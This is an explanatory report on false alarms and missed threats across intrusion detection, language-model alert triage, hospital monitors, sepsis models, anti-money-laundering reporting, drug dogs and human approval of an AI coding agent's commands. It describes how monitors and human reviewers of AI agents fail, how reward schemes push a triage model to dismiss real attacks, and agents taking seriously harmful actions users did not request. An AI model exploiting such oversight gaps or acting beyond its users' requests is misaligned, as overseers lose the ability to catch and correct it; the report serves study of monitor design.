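Detectors that adapt to changes in normal activity can miss attacks. One of Canale's detectors gives less weight to signals that occur often. When the simulated company installed 300 new harmless programs a day, the detector largely discounted the appearance of a new program, and it caught only 5% of attacks that used new malicious programs, down from 70%. Exempting coding agents from the rules they often trigger carries the same risk, because an attacker could use the same commands. Sophos recommends adjusting some rules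 for known agents and leaving others in force, on the grounds that some actions are risky whoever performs them.

### Language models that sort alerts

Security teams have long triaged alerts, sorting those they can close from those that need investigation. Language models can now do some of this work. In the available tests, they often remove many false alarms, but some models also discard a large share of the real attacks.

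Canale let a language model close any alert from the simulated network that the model confidently judged harmless. False alarms fell from 32.7 a day to 2.7 with Google's Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and 3.3 with Gemini 4. Earlier stages of the system had detected 39 attacks. Flash-lite closed every alert for 17 of them and Gemini 4 for 12, so analysts saw no sign of those attacks.

Over the day and a half that Canale scored, each model removed about 45 false alarms, or roughly three or four for every attack it missed. That trade is worthwhile only if missing an attack does no more harm than having to read a few extra alerts. However, the simulation contained far more attacks than a real network would, and 57% of the alerts that reached the models were correct. If attacks were rarer and the models' error rates stayed the same, the models would remove many more false alarms for every attack they missed.

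Limiting the model's authority helped. In a later version, alerts with a risk score of 0.9 or more went straight to analysts, and the model could close others only if it stated a confidence of at least 0.9. Detection also improved, so most attacks reached analysts whatever the model decided. Across three simulated networks, Gemini 4 reduced false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day without losing any of the 127 detected attacks, although only 25 of those depended on its verdict. On three new networks, it lost four attacks. The rules that fed the model caused more misses than the model did. The whole system detected 88% of attacks of the types used to tune those rules, but only 17% of other types.

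Rewards can also make a triage model too willing to dismiss alerts. Canale trained a small model by reinforcement learning, giving it 1 point for closing a false alarm and none for sending one to a person. Closing a real attack cost it 1 point, and sending one to a person earned 0.5. For an alert with probability p of being an attack, closing it earns (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p on average and sending it to a person earns 0.5p. Closing therefore pays whenever

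1 − 2p > 0.5p, or p < 0.4

Under this reward scheme, an alert with a 39% chance of being an attack would be worth closing. Before reinforcement learning, the model wrongly closed 36% of alerts about attack types absent from its training. Afterwards it wrongly closed 43% to 86%, depending on the training run. Canale considers the reward a plausible explanation for the increase but could not test this directly.

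Models also miss attacks when they treat a lack of evidence as a sign that an alert is harmless. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of using GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, on 1,247 alerts from a recorded attack scenario. The model could search the surrounding logs before deciding. All five methods dismissed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. With one common method, the model dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something. When one method asked the model to review its own decisions, it corrected 16 errors and introduced 79.

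Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, a system in which one AI agent proposes a verdict, another challenges it and a third decides. AIDA may dismiss an alert only if it has positive evidence that the activity is harmless or has searched thoroughly enough. It missed 3.1% of attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. Since 18.0% of all alerts were related to attacks, this implies only about a dozen false alarms.

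Two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Passing on every alert from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, slightly better than AIDA. Nobody could have known in advance that the rules would separate the alerts so well, but because they did, the test is a weak guide to how well AIDA distinguishes attacks from similar harmless activity.

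Simple methods can beat language models in other tests. *CT0* (2026) describes a security model that ranked groups of alerts using only their signatures and rough counts. When analysts could review about a quarter of the groups, the model's ranking kept 6.0% of those related to attacks, ranking by count alone kept 42.4%, and random selection would have kept about 25%.

Some models make the opposite error and flag too many harmless cases. An agent tested in *SIR-Bench* (2026) missed only 14 of 475 real threats but raised false alarms on 85 of 319 harmless cases (27%). In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-4o-mini treated 18 of 50 harmless alerts as threats in one test and 16 of 30 in another. The much stronger GPT-5 dismissed all 30 harmless alerts in the second test but missed one of the five real threats. The language models in these studies therefore don't share a general tendency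 to inflate threats.

The most encouraging field result comes from a machine-learning system that is not a language model. Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025), in *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, trained it on analysts' past decisions. Over six months in a working security centre, it reduced the alerts shown to analysts by 61%, with a miss rate of 1.36%. Two of the three researchers worked for Sophos. A system trained this way may also repeat analysts' mistakes, which are hard to detect if the analysts' decisions are treated as correct.

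### What applies to monitoring AI agents

A monitor for AI agents faces much the same statistical problem as an intrusion detector, so its operators can borrow several practices. They can record separately whether a rule matched correctly, whether the user had authorised the action and whether any harm followed. They can test the monitor on kinds of misbehaviour its designers did not have in mind. If a second model sorts the flags, they can count the real incidents it filters out as well as the false alarms.

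Labelled examples are harder to obtain for AI agents than for intrusion detection. Successful intrusions are rare too, but the Illinois centre had forensic reports on 227 of them from 20 years, and malware researchers have large collections of malicious programs. Developers have far fewer confirmed cases of agents working against their users in ordinary use, so they rely heavily on staged examples. The labels are also easier to dispute, because investigators can often show that somebody used a stolen password, while an agent's intent is harder to establish.

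Permission is also a less useful clue with AI agents. An outsider who logs in to a company's server has usually crossed a clear boundary, but an AI agent's user has already given it some access. The monitor has to decide whether the agent went beyond the user's request, and a profile of normal activity may not show that.

An AI agent's monitor can often see context that security analysts lack. One of the security operations centres that Alahmadi and colleagues studied investigated heavy traffic from a customer to another company before learning that the customer had recently bought that company. With an AI agent, the explanation may be in the user's request or the agent's written reasoning, which the monitor can read alongside the action. Developers can also rerun the agent with different instructions to see whether it behaves the same way, which a security team cannot do with a human intruder.

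## What do frequent false alarms do to the people who answer them?

Intensive care nurses, like security analysts, receive far more alarms than they need. A bedside monitor tracks a patient's heartbeat, breathing, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and raises an alarm when a reading crosses a limit or the heart's rhythm looks abnormal. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) describes a patient's death at a prestigious American hospital, reported in the news in 2010. The monitor had raised several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

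Researchers have counted hospital alarms, filmed nurses responding to them and tested ways to reduce them. Most of the alarms need no action. The evidence that they slow staff's response to real emergencies is weaker.

### How many hospital alarms need a response

Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, during March 2013. The monitors of 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms in 31 days. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound. Each occupied bed averaged 187 audible alarms a day, or about one every eight minutes.

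Four nurse scientists reviewed 12,671 alarms of six kinds that signal a possibly dangerous heart rhythm. They looked at seven electrical recordings of the heart and, when available, at blood pressure and oxygen, which should drop if the heart stops pumping. They judged 88.8% of the alarms false, for a precision of about 11%. When pairs of reviewers rated the same 300 alarms, they agreed on 95%.

A few patients produced a large share of the alarms. One patient, whose heartbeat gave a weak electrical signal in most of the recordings, accounted for 5,725 of the reviewed alarms, or 45%. Even if all of those were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too. Another patient had a persistent irregular heartbeat and an average heart rate of 130 to 135, just above the hospital's default limit of 130. This patient's monitor averaged 211 alarms an hour for six days. The nurse could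 have raised the limit to 150 and turned the alarm for the irregular rhythm into a silent message, but did neither.

Many correct alarms were for episodes that didn't need treatment either. The reviewers confirmed 168 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially fatal rhythm, after excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 of the 168 episodes lasted at least 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment. All 12 were life-threatening, and they occurred in six patients, five of whom died.

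Hospital monitors also produce what security analysts call benign triggers, which are correct alarms about harmless events. For this reason, *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (Bonafide et al., 2015) uses the terms "valid" and "actionable" instead of "true" and "false". An alarm was valid if it correctly described the patient's condition, and actionable if it also led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation. In a children's intensive care unit, 75.6% of the alarms about patients' condition were valid but only 12.9% were actionable. On a general ward, 38.9% were valid and 1.0% actionable. Better sensors could reduce the invalid alarms, but reducing valid alarms that need no action would take different alarm limits or more knowledge of the patient.

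### Whether nurses slow down

Bonafide and colleagues also measured how long nurses took to respond. They placed up to six cameras in each patient's room and filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 children over 210 hours. For each potentially critical alarm that went off while no clinician was in the room, they measured the time until the nurse entered or looked in. Then they compared these times with the number of non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours.

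| Non-actionable alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: three-quarters answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: three-quarters answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

In intensive care, the median response was ten times slower after 80 or more unneeded alarms than after fewer than 30, although the 80-or-more group contained only 27 alarms. On the ward, the median barely changed, but the slowest responses became much slower. A statistical model fitted to all the response times estimated the increase at 2.8 to 8.5 minutes in intensive care and 7.7 to 15.6 minutes on the ward.

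The study was too small to adjust for how busy the nurses were or how ill the children were, and either could explain some of the delay. Bonafide and colleagues say only that alarm fatigue may account for their findings. The nurses also knew they were being filmed, and four said they had responded faster because of it.

A slower response can also be reasonable. If a child's monitor has already raised 80 unneeded alarms, the next one is probably unneeded too, and a nurse with other patients may be right to finish another task first. The delay matters if nurses are also slow when the alarm is real.

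The same research group later filmed 38 nurses and 100 children for 551 hours. Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that this time, the number of unneeded alarms in the previous two hours had no clear effect on how quickly nurses responded. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* adds that nurses answered the actionable alarms in under a minute on average. The hospital, where the study took place, sees this as a sign that the nurses were highly skilled at predicting which alarms would matter.

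That is evidence against a strong cry-wolf effect, in which people who have heard many false alarms also ignore real ones. But it comes from only 50 alarms, and a single fatal delay may not show up in an average.

Other results from the larger study suggest that workload and tiredness affect response times. Livernois reports in *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* that nurses with one patient took 3.5 minutes to respond, while those with more than one took 10.6 minutes. Responses became 15% slower with each hour of a shift. Nurses took 1.2 minutes to respond to alarms for potentially fatal heart rhythms and 10.4 minutes to respond to other alarms.

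Bonafide and colleagues suggested that years of unneeded alarms may matter more than those in the last two hours. Consistent with that idea, nurses with a year or less of experience responded in 4.4 minutes, and more experienced nurses in 8.8. But experienced nurses may just be better at recognising alarms that can wait. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, a survey of 70 German nurses, doesn't support the idea. Nurses who worked more than eight days a month reported about as much alarm fatigue as those who worked fewer, although a sample of that size could easily miss a modest difference.

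Ignoring an alarm is often a considered decision. *Nurses failed to respond to nearly 70% of alarms*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a study in which observers followed nine nurses on a children's unit. The nurses chose not to respond to 67% of alarms, most often because the circumstances were reassuring, such as when a medical team was already in the room. If only about 1% of a ward's alarms need action, a nurse who ran to all of them would have little time for anything else, so the low response rate is not necessarily neglect, as the headline makes it sound.

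Researchers still have no good estimate of how much fatigue a given number of alarms causes. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that they haven't agreed on how to measure alarm fatigue. The two filmed studies suggest that unneeded alarms can delay responses to ambiguous alarms, but that nurses still react quickly when they have other information that something is wrong. Someone reviewing an AI monitor's flags may have no such information unless the monitor supplies it.

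### Compliance and reliance

Psychologists who study automated warnings distinguish compliance, which means acting on an alarm, from reliance, which means relaxing when there is no alarm. False alarms reduce compliance. Bonafide and colleagues note that in laboratory experiments people quickly learn to ignore alarms that are often false, or to respond to them more slowly. Reliance falls when a monitor misses real problems, because people learn that silence does not guarantee safety.

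A monitor is useful only if people rely on it to some extent, as a nurse does when leaving the room. Too much reliance is dangerous if the monitor misses a lot. False alarms can also reduce reliance, because somebody who decides after many of them that a monitor is faulty may stop trusting its silence as well as its alarms.

A simple calculation shows when each matters more. Let d be the monitor's detection rate, c the share of correct alarms that people act on, and u the share of missed threats that people notice for themselves. Then

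share of threats that somebody deals with = dc + (1 − d)u

Low compliance reduces c, and heavy reliance reduces u. The next table uses invented values for both and compares a monitor that detects 90% of threats with one that detects 33%.

| How people behave | Monitor detects 90% | Monitor detects 33% |
|---|---|---|
| Act on 90% of correct alarms, notice 60% of missed threats | 87% | 70% |
| Low compliance: act on 50% of correct alarms | 51% | 57% |
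| Heavy reliance: notice 10% of missed threats | 82% | 36% |

Lost compliance causes most of the harm with the better monitor, because nearly every threat sets off an alarm that somebody has to answer. Heavy reliance is worse with the weaker one, since most threats never set off an alarm. The filmed studies of nurses measured compliance and did not test what nurses missed while the monitors were quiet.

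### A sepsis model that over-alerted and missed cases

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can damage the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software, introduced a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals have used it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They counted a score of 6 or more as an alert and found that the model detected about a third of sepsis cases.

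| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases while raising alerts in 18% of all stays. Its precision was 12% and its false alarm rate 17%. Sepsis occurred in about 7% of stays, so rarity explains only part of the low precision. The larger problem was that the model was poor at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it. Its d′, the signal detection measure of this ability, was only about 0.5, compared with 2.1 for the example monitor at the start of the report. Moving the threshold could not have made this a good monitor. If the scores followed bell curves, detecting 80% of sepsis cases would have meant flagging more than 60% of patients without sepsis.

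Doctors had also already recognised many of the cases. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, about one for every 38 hospital stays with an alert. Wong, Otles and colleagues found the model poorly calibrated, but poor calibration alone does not establish threat inflation. They say the alerts create a large burden of alert fatigue, but they counted alerts and did not measure how staff reacted.

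Epic had reported a 0.76 to 0.83 chance that a patient with sepsis scores higher than one without, while the Michigan figure was 0.63 (guessing would give 0.5). University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers, Karandeep Singh, who explained that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened. A model built that way learns partly to predict what doctors have already noticed. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. Results also varied between hospitals, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that earlier outside evaluations ranged from 0.47 to 0.83.

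Epic released a second version in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, February 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits to four American health systems. The new version scored 0.82 to 0.92 on the same measure, and the original scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. With each site's threshold set to detect 60% of cases, the new version's precision was 13% to 26%, about twice the original's.

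The model had become much better at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it, but at least 74% of the patients it flagged still did not have sepsis. The burden was heavier when measured by individual alerts, because staff would have had to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce their number, but the researchers point out that it could not make them more accurate.

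The score needed to detect 60% of cases also ranged from 14 at the University of Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore get many more alerts or misses than it expected. All four sites had adjusted the model to their own past patients, so hospitals that skip this step may see worse results. The study didn't test whether the alerts saved lives.

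### Fewer alarms

The easiest way to reduce alarms is to move the limit that triggers them. Dartmouth-Hitchcock's *Alarm Management* describes an analysis of more than 150,000 hours of recordings from general hospital wards. Setting the blood-oxygen limit at 80% instead of 88% would have removed 88% of the oxygen alarms. Waiting 15 seconds before sounding the alarm would have removed 71% of the rest. Together, the changes would have left three or four of every 100 oxygen alarms.

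Lowering the oxygen limit raises the monitor's threshold for an alarm, which removes alarms about mild drops in oxygen whether or not they matter. Waiting 15 seconds before sounding the alarm adds evidence, because a reading that stays low that long is less likely to come from a loose sensor or a brief movement. The wait also delays the alarm in a real emergency.

Delays could remove many alarms elsewhere too. In a Kenyan newborn unit, *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* recorded 565,413 alarms, 87% of which lasted 30 seconds or less. But brief alarms are sometimes important, and neither analysis shows what happens to patients when a hospital stops sounding them.

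One children's hospital tracked some of those effects. Philips' *Time series evaluation of improvement interventions to reduce alarm notifications* (2026), a summary of a study published in 2020, reports that a set of changes cut initial alarm notifications from 71 to 22 a day per monitored bed. Nurses were more satisfied and reported faster, more appropriate responses. Emergency team calls and transfers to intensive care did not change, but serious events are rare enough that a small increase in harm could go unnoticed. Philips also sells patient monitors, and a before-and-after study cannot rule out other causes for the improvements.

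Response times don't necessarily recover when alarms become rarer. At Harlem Hospital in New York, response times got worse as the number of alarms fell, according to The Hospitalist's *Alarm reductions don't improve ICU response times*. Afua Kunadu, who presented the results at a conference, called them "a big surprise" and suggested that staff might take years to unlearn their habits. If so, people may keep ignoring a monitor that launched with too many false alarms, even after it has been improved. But the result comes from one hospital's programme, and something else may have slowed the staff.

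Making important alarms easy to recognise may work better than only reducing the number of alarms. Researchers at Ohio State University changed a system that had relayed every alarm to nurses in the same way. They added a distinctive tone and a spoken message to alarms that needed immediate action. AONL's *Alarm customization improves nurse response times* reports that response times improved by 15% to 59%. In the first study by Bonafide and colleagues, by contrast, the message on a nurse's phone gave only a room number and the word "monitor".

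### Whether correct alerts help

Removing false alarms is worthwhile only if people can do something useful about the alarms that remain. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested this in a randomised trial with 6,030 patients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function that doctors often overlook. All the patients met the standard laboratory definition, so the alerts were correct by that definition. For about half the patients, a pop-up appeared when a clinician who could order treatment opened the patient's record. For the rest, the software logged an alert without displaying it.

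The alerts modestly changed what clinicians did. Patients in the alert group were more likely to have kidney injury on their list of medical problems (70.0% compared with 63.0%) and to receive an order for intravenous fluids within a day (38.4% compared with 34.8%). But their outcomes were no better. Within 14 days, 21.3% of the alert group had died, needed dialysis or got worse, compared with 20.9% of the other patients.

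At the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% of the other patients. Only 765 of the patients were at these hospitals, and the researchers chose to compare teaching with non-teaching hospitals after seeing the results, so chance may have exaggerated the difference. The changes in care they measured did not explain the higher death rate. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an extra correct warning is harmless. Before the trial, Wilson, Martin and colleagues had noted that kidney injury has no proven general treatment and that an alert might prompt unnecessary or harmful action.

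The trial compared alerts with no alerts, so it cannot show what happens when a hospital removes false alarms.

A more specific alert, which gave clinicians a particular decision to make, did better. Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues (2023), in *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, tested it in patients with kidney injury who were taking drugs that could worsen the injury. According to Zoler's conference report, *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (2022), clinicians stopped the risky drugs significantly more often when they received an alert, and one subgroup of patients had better outcomes.

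Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, combined 13 studies covering 41,837 patients. They found no clear effect on deaths (relative risk 0.96, margin of error 0.89 to 1.03). Kidney injury was 9% less likely to get worse with alerts, and 15% less likely when the alerts came with treatment advice. The evidence for this benefit was still incomplete in the randomised trials alone. Patients in the alert groups were 16% more likely to have dialysis and 45% more likely to see a kidney specialist. More dialysis could mean that doctors caught serious cases sooner or that they treated some patients unnecessarily.

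Continuous monitoring after surgery has also produced mixed results. ReachMD's *Continuous Postoperative Monitoring Reduces Hypoxemia, Not Other Thresholds* (2026) describes a trial in higher-risk patients. Some patients had nurses who could see continuous readings, while others had nurses who checked every four hours. Patients whose nurses could see continuous readings spent less time with low blood oxygen. Time with low blood pressure or a fast heart rate did not differ significantly, and treatments and complications were broadly similar. Interruptions to the monitoring and incomplete records make the result hard to interpret.

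### People who approve an AI agent's actions

Software can wear down people's attention without raising false alarms. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users by default to approve each command before it ran. Such a prompt isn't a warning of danger, so one about a harmless command is not quite a false alarm. But the user, like a nurse answering alarms, has to pick out a few cases that matter from a great many that don't.

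In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of these prompts. In an earlier article, it gave a figure of 93% and blamed "approval fatigue" for people's declining attention. A high approval rate does not prove inattention. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfectly careful user who rejected only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9%. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, which suggests that they are willing to object. But people can reject a plan for reasons unrelated to danger.

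An experiment by Anthropic provides better evidence. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and told them only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it would not run anything dangerous. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. About 17% of testers blocked it when it came early in a session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts.

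The decline is consistent with fatigue, but fatigue during the session can't explain most of the failures, because about 83% of testers approved the command even when it came early. They may have brought the habit of approving from earlier work, or may not have cared much about the result. Testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been fast clickers from the start, in which case some of the decline reflects which testers remained rather than a change in anyone's attention. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers blocked, so it's impossible to tell whether they became worse at recognising danger or only less willing to object.

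The testers worked in an artificial setting with no code of their own at risk, which probably made them less careful than people at work. They also knew somebody was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the results to justify making its automated check the default, so it had an interest in human review looking poor. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss on those grounds, but the exact figures may not apply to developers working on their own projects.

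Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This agrees with the experiment, but Anthropic did not randomly assign users to a method. People who approve commands manually may do different work, and the flagged sessions may not represent ordinary use.

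By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let the agent run almost any command without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off. Drew and colleagues describe the same behaviour in hospitals, where staff sometimes silence alarms without checking the patient or disable them permanently. Once people have disabled a monitor's alarms, its accuracy no longer matters because nobody receives them.

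An automated check removes most of the prompts, so users no longer have to stay alert through hundreds of harmless requests. But they now rely on the check to catch harmful actions, and when it wrongly allows one, the action goes ahead without anyone reviewing it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

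## Does rewarding detection produce false accusations?

People who raise alarms often have something to gain or lose from each one, unlike the nurses and users who answer them. A bank can face a large fine for overlooking money laundering but none for reporting an innocent customer. Some AI developers train models by rewarding them for each mistake the models catch. If misses are penalized heavily and false alarms hardly at all, the best policy is to raise alarms constantly, even for somebody who judges every case correctly.

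### How rewards set the threshold

Suppose a monitor gains 10 points for each confirmed threat, loses 10 for each miss and loses x for each false alarm.

| | Threat | Harmless case |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | +10 | −x |
| No flag | −10 | 0 |

By the cost rule from Ling and Sheng, with points in place of money, the monitor should flag a case if its probability p of being a threat satisfies

p > x / (x + 20)

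where 20 is the difference between catching a threat and missing it.

| Penalty for a false alarm (x) | Flag when the chance of a threat exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 4.8% |
| 20 | 50% |
| 180 | 90% |

If false alarms carry no penalty, the monitor should flag every case it cannot rule out. A penalty of 1 per false alarm is enough to make it ignore cases with less than about a 5% chance of being a real threat.

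The penalty can be too high. The threshold is right when x/20 equals the real loss from a false alarm divided by the real loss from a miss. In the million-action example, where the loss was 10 for a review and 100,000 for a miss, x should be only 0.002. That would be much too small if every flag led the police to search somebody's car.

Rewards that give a monitor a low threshold cause threat inflation only if they also favor exaggeration, for example because reviewers read only the flags marked "critical". Developers can remove the incentive to exaggerate with a proper scoring rule, which gives the highest average score when the monitor reports the probability it actually estimates.

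### Fines for missed money laundering

Banks monitor their customers' transfers and report suspicious ones to the government. US authorities fine banks for failing to report money laundering, but not for reporting innocent people. Bob Dole, a former Senate majority leader, was among the innocent people reported. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) presents a mathematical model of how such fines affect reporting.

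In the model, the bank pays to check a transfer and receives a signal of high or low suspicion. It then decides whether to file a report, which also costs money. The government learns from the report that the bank finds the transfer suspicious, but not how suspicious. The government investigates some transfers, putting more effort into those more likely to be laundering. If it uncovers laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank.

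Let α be the share of transfers that are laundering and δ the chance that the signal is right. After a low signal, the chance of laundering is

β = α(1 − δ) / (α(1 − δ) + (1 − α)δ)

If the government investigates an unreported transfer with probability I and the fine is F, staying silent costs the bank βIF on average. Filing a report costs c. The bank will therefore report even a low-signal transfer when

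βIF > c, or F > c / (βI)

In an invented example, 1% of transfers are laundering, the signal is right 90% of the time, checking a transfer costs $20 and filing a report costs $100. The chance of laundering is 8.3% after a high signal and 0.11% after a low one. When the bank reports only high-signal transfers, the government investigates 1% of the transfers it doesn't report.

| Fine | What the bank does | Share of reports that concern laundering | Share of laundering the government uncovers |
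|---|---|---|---|
| Below $38,000 | Checks and reports nothing | – | 9% |
| $340,000 to $8.9 million | Reports high-signal transfers | 8.3% | 67% |
| Above $8.9 million | Reports everything | 1% | 9% |

(Between $38,000 and $340,000, the model has no stable outcome of this kind.)

In the middle row, a reported transfer is 74 times as likely to be laundering as an unreported one, so the government investigates 74% of reports. If the bank reports every transfer, each one has a 1% chance of being laundering, the same as a transfer picked at random, so the government does no better than it would without reports.

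Even then, the bank hasn't misjudged anything. It still knows which transfers gave a high signal, but its reports omit that information. A monitor that outputs only yes or no has the same limitation.

Takáts suggests lowering the fines, or guaranteeing a period without fines to banks with good reporting records. Another remedy is to charge banks a fee for each report. In the example, each extra $100 in filing costs adds $8.9 million to the fine at which the bank starts to report everything. The fee is meant to make banks selective, so the government could return the money to the industry. Takáts also concludes that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. Greater harm leads the government to investigate more, which already makes failing to report riskier for the bank.

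American data from the period fit the model. FinCEN, the agency that collects the reports, raised its fines for failing to report from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports that banks and similar institutions filed each year grew by about 20,000 annually between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 annually between 2001 and 2004. Money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. FinCEN complained that institutions were filing reports "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious". But Takáts calls the evidence scattered, and national trends cannot establish that fines caused the decline in prosecutions, since prosecutors may have had other priorities after the attacks of September 2001.

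Italian data point the other way. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, compared banks before and after official inspections. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities then took action, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. Both results fit the model if American banks faced too much pressure and Italian banks too little, although neither dataset tests that explanation.

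### Dogs that alert too often

Lex, a drug dog in Bloomington, Illinois, was rewarded with a rubber hose stuffed with a sock every time he alerted in the field. In *United States of America v. Larry Bentley*, federal appeals judge Wood (2015) called this "a terrible way to promote accurate detection". Lex alerted on 93% of the vehicles he sniffed, and officers found drugs after 59.5% of his alerts.

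The head of the institute that trained Lex blamed the high alert rate on the police calling him only when they already suspected drugs. That can explain why so many of the vehicles contained drugs, but it doesn't make the alerts informative. Even if every vehicle Lex ignored was clean, 55% of all the vehicles contained drugs (93% × 59.5%), so an alert raised the chance of drugs only from 55% to 59.5%. He would have alerted on about 84% of the clean vehicles. Some of those may still have smelled of drugs that somebody had removed, which would make his record better than it looks.

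The case doesn't establish that the reward caused the alerts, because nobody compared Lex with a similar dog whose handler rewarded only confirmed finds. The court upheld Bentley's conviction and considered a field accuracy of 59.5% high enough for an alert to help justify a search.

Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer (2011) tested the effect of handlers' beliefs more directly in *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes*. They recruited 18 teams of handlers and dogs trained to find drugs or explosives, and each team did eight short searches in a church. The researchers told handlers that a piece of red paper marked a target scent in some rooms, but they had hidden no drugs or explosives anywhere. Handlers reported 225 alerts.

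The paper markers had a clearer effect on where handlers reported alerts than on how many they reported. The average number of alerts did not differ between conditions, but searches without any alert were more common in rooms without markers. In rooms with markers, handlers reported more alerts at the marked spot than elsewhere. According to UC Davis (2011), the markers drew more alerts than hidden sausages and tennis balls did. The experiment did not vary rewards, so it supports a claim about expectations but provides little evidence about incentives.

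Other specialists criticised the design. Ensminger and Papet (2011), in *Cueing and Probable Cause*, point out that an experimenter had briefly placed bags of marijuana and gunpowder in each room, so traces of real scent may have remained. The researchers also did not film the searches, so no one can tell whether dogs responded to their handlers' cues or handlers reported alerts that the dogs never gave. A handler who has been told where the drugs are also has a stronger expectation of finding them than an officer with a hunch at a traffic stop.

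In a later experiment, *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior*, DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020) had 59 teams search three areas, the last of which contained no target. They told some handlers that there were exactly two targets and gave others no number. False alerts were about equally common in both groups. However, the groups also reported similar expectations of finding something in the empty area, so the instructions may not have changed what handlers believed. Forty percent of the professional teams gave a false alert in the empty area, even though nobody had deceived their handlers.

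Police departments may also have financial reasons to welcome alerts. Andy Falco, a former dog handler who now testifies for defence lawyers, told NPR that departments care about how much money they can seize from cars after an alert. One association of police dog handlers runs tests in which neither the handler nor the examiner knows where the drugs are. Sometimes it hides none for several searches in a row, and some new teams have failed these runs. Fred Helfers, who designed the tests, thought the handlers had kept searching until they saw an alert that wasn't there.

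Better detection can come with frequent false alerts. *Explosive detection canines in the field* reports a test of 56 teams at three sites. The teams at the most successful site also had the highest false alert rate, at 15% in realistic searches and 13% in certification tests. A lower threshold for alerting would produce this pattern even if those teams were no less skilled.

### The curl bug bounty

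Curl is a widely used open-source tool for transferring data. Its developers paid bounties for reports of security vulnerabilities until January 2026, when they stopped because of a flood of worthless AI-written reports. ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped* reports that seven submissions had arrived within 16 hours, and 20 since the start of the year. Some described real bugs, but none described a vulnerability.

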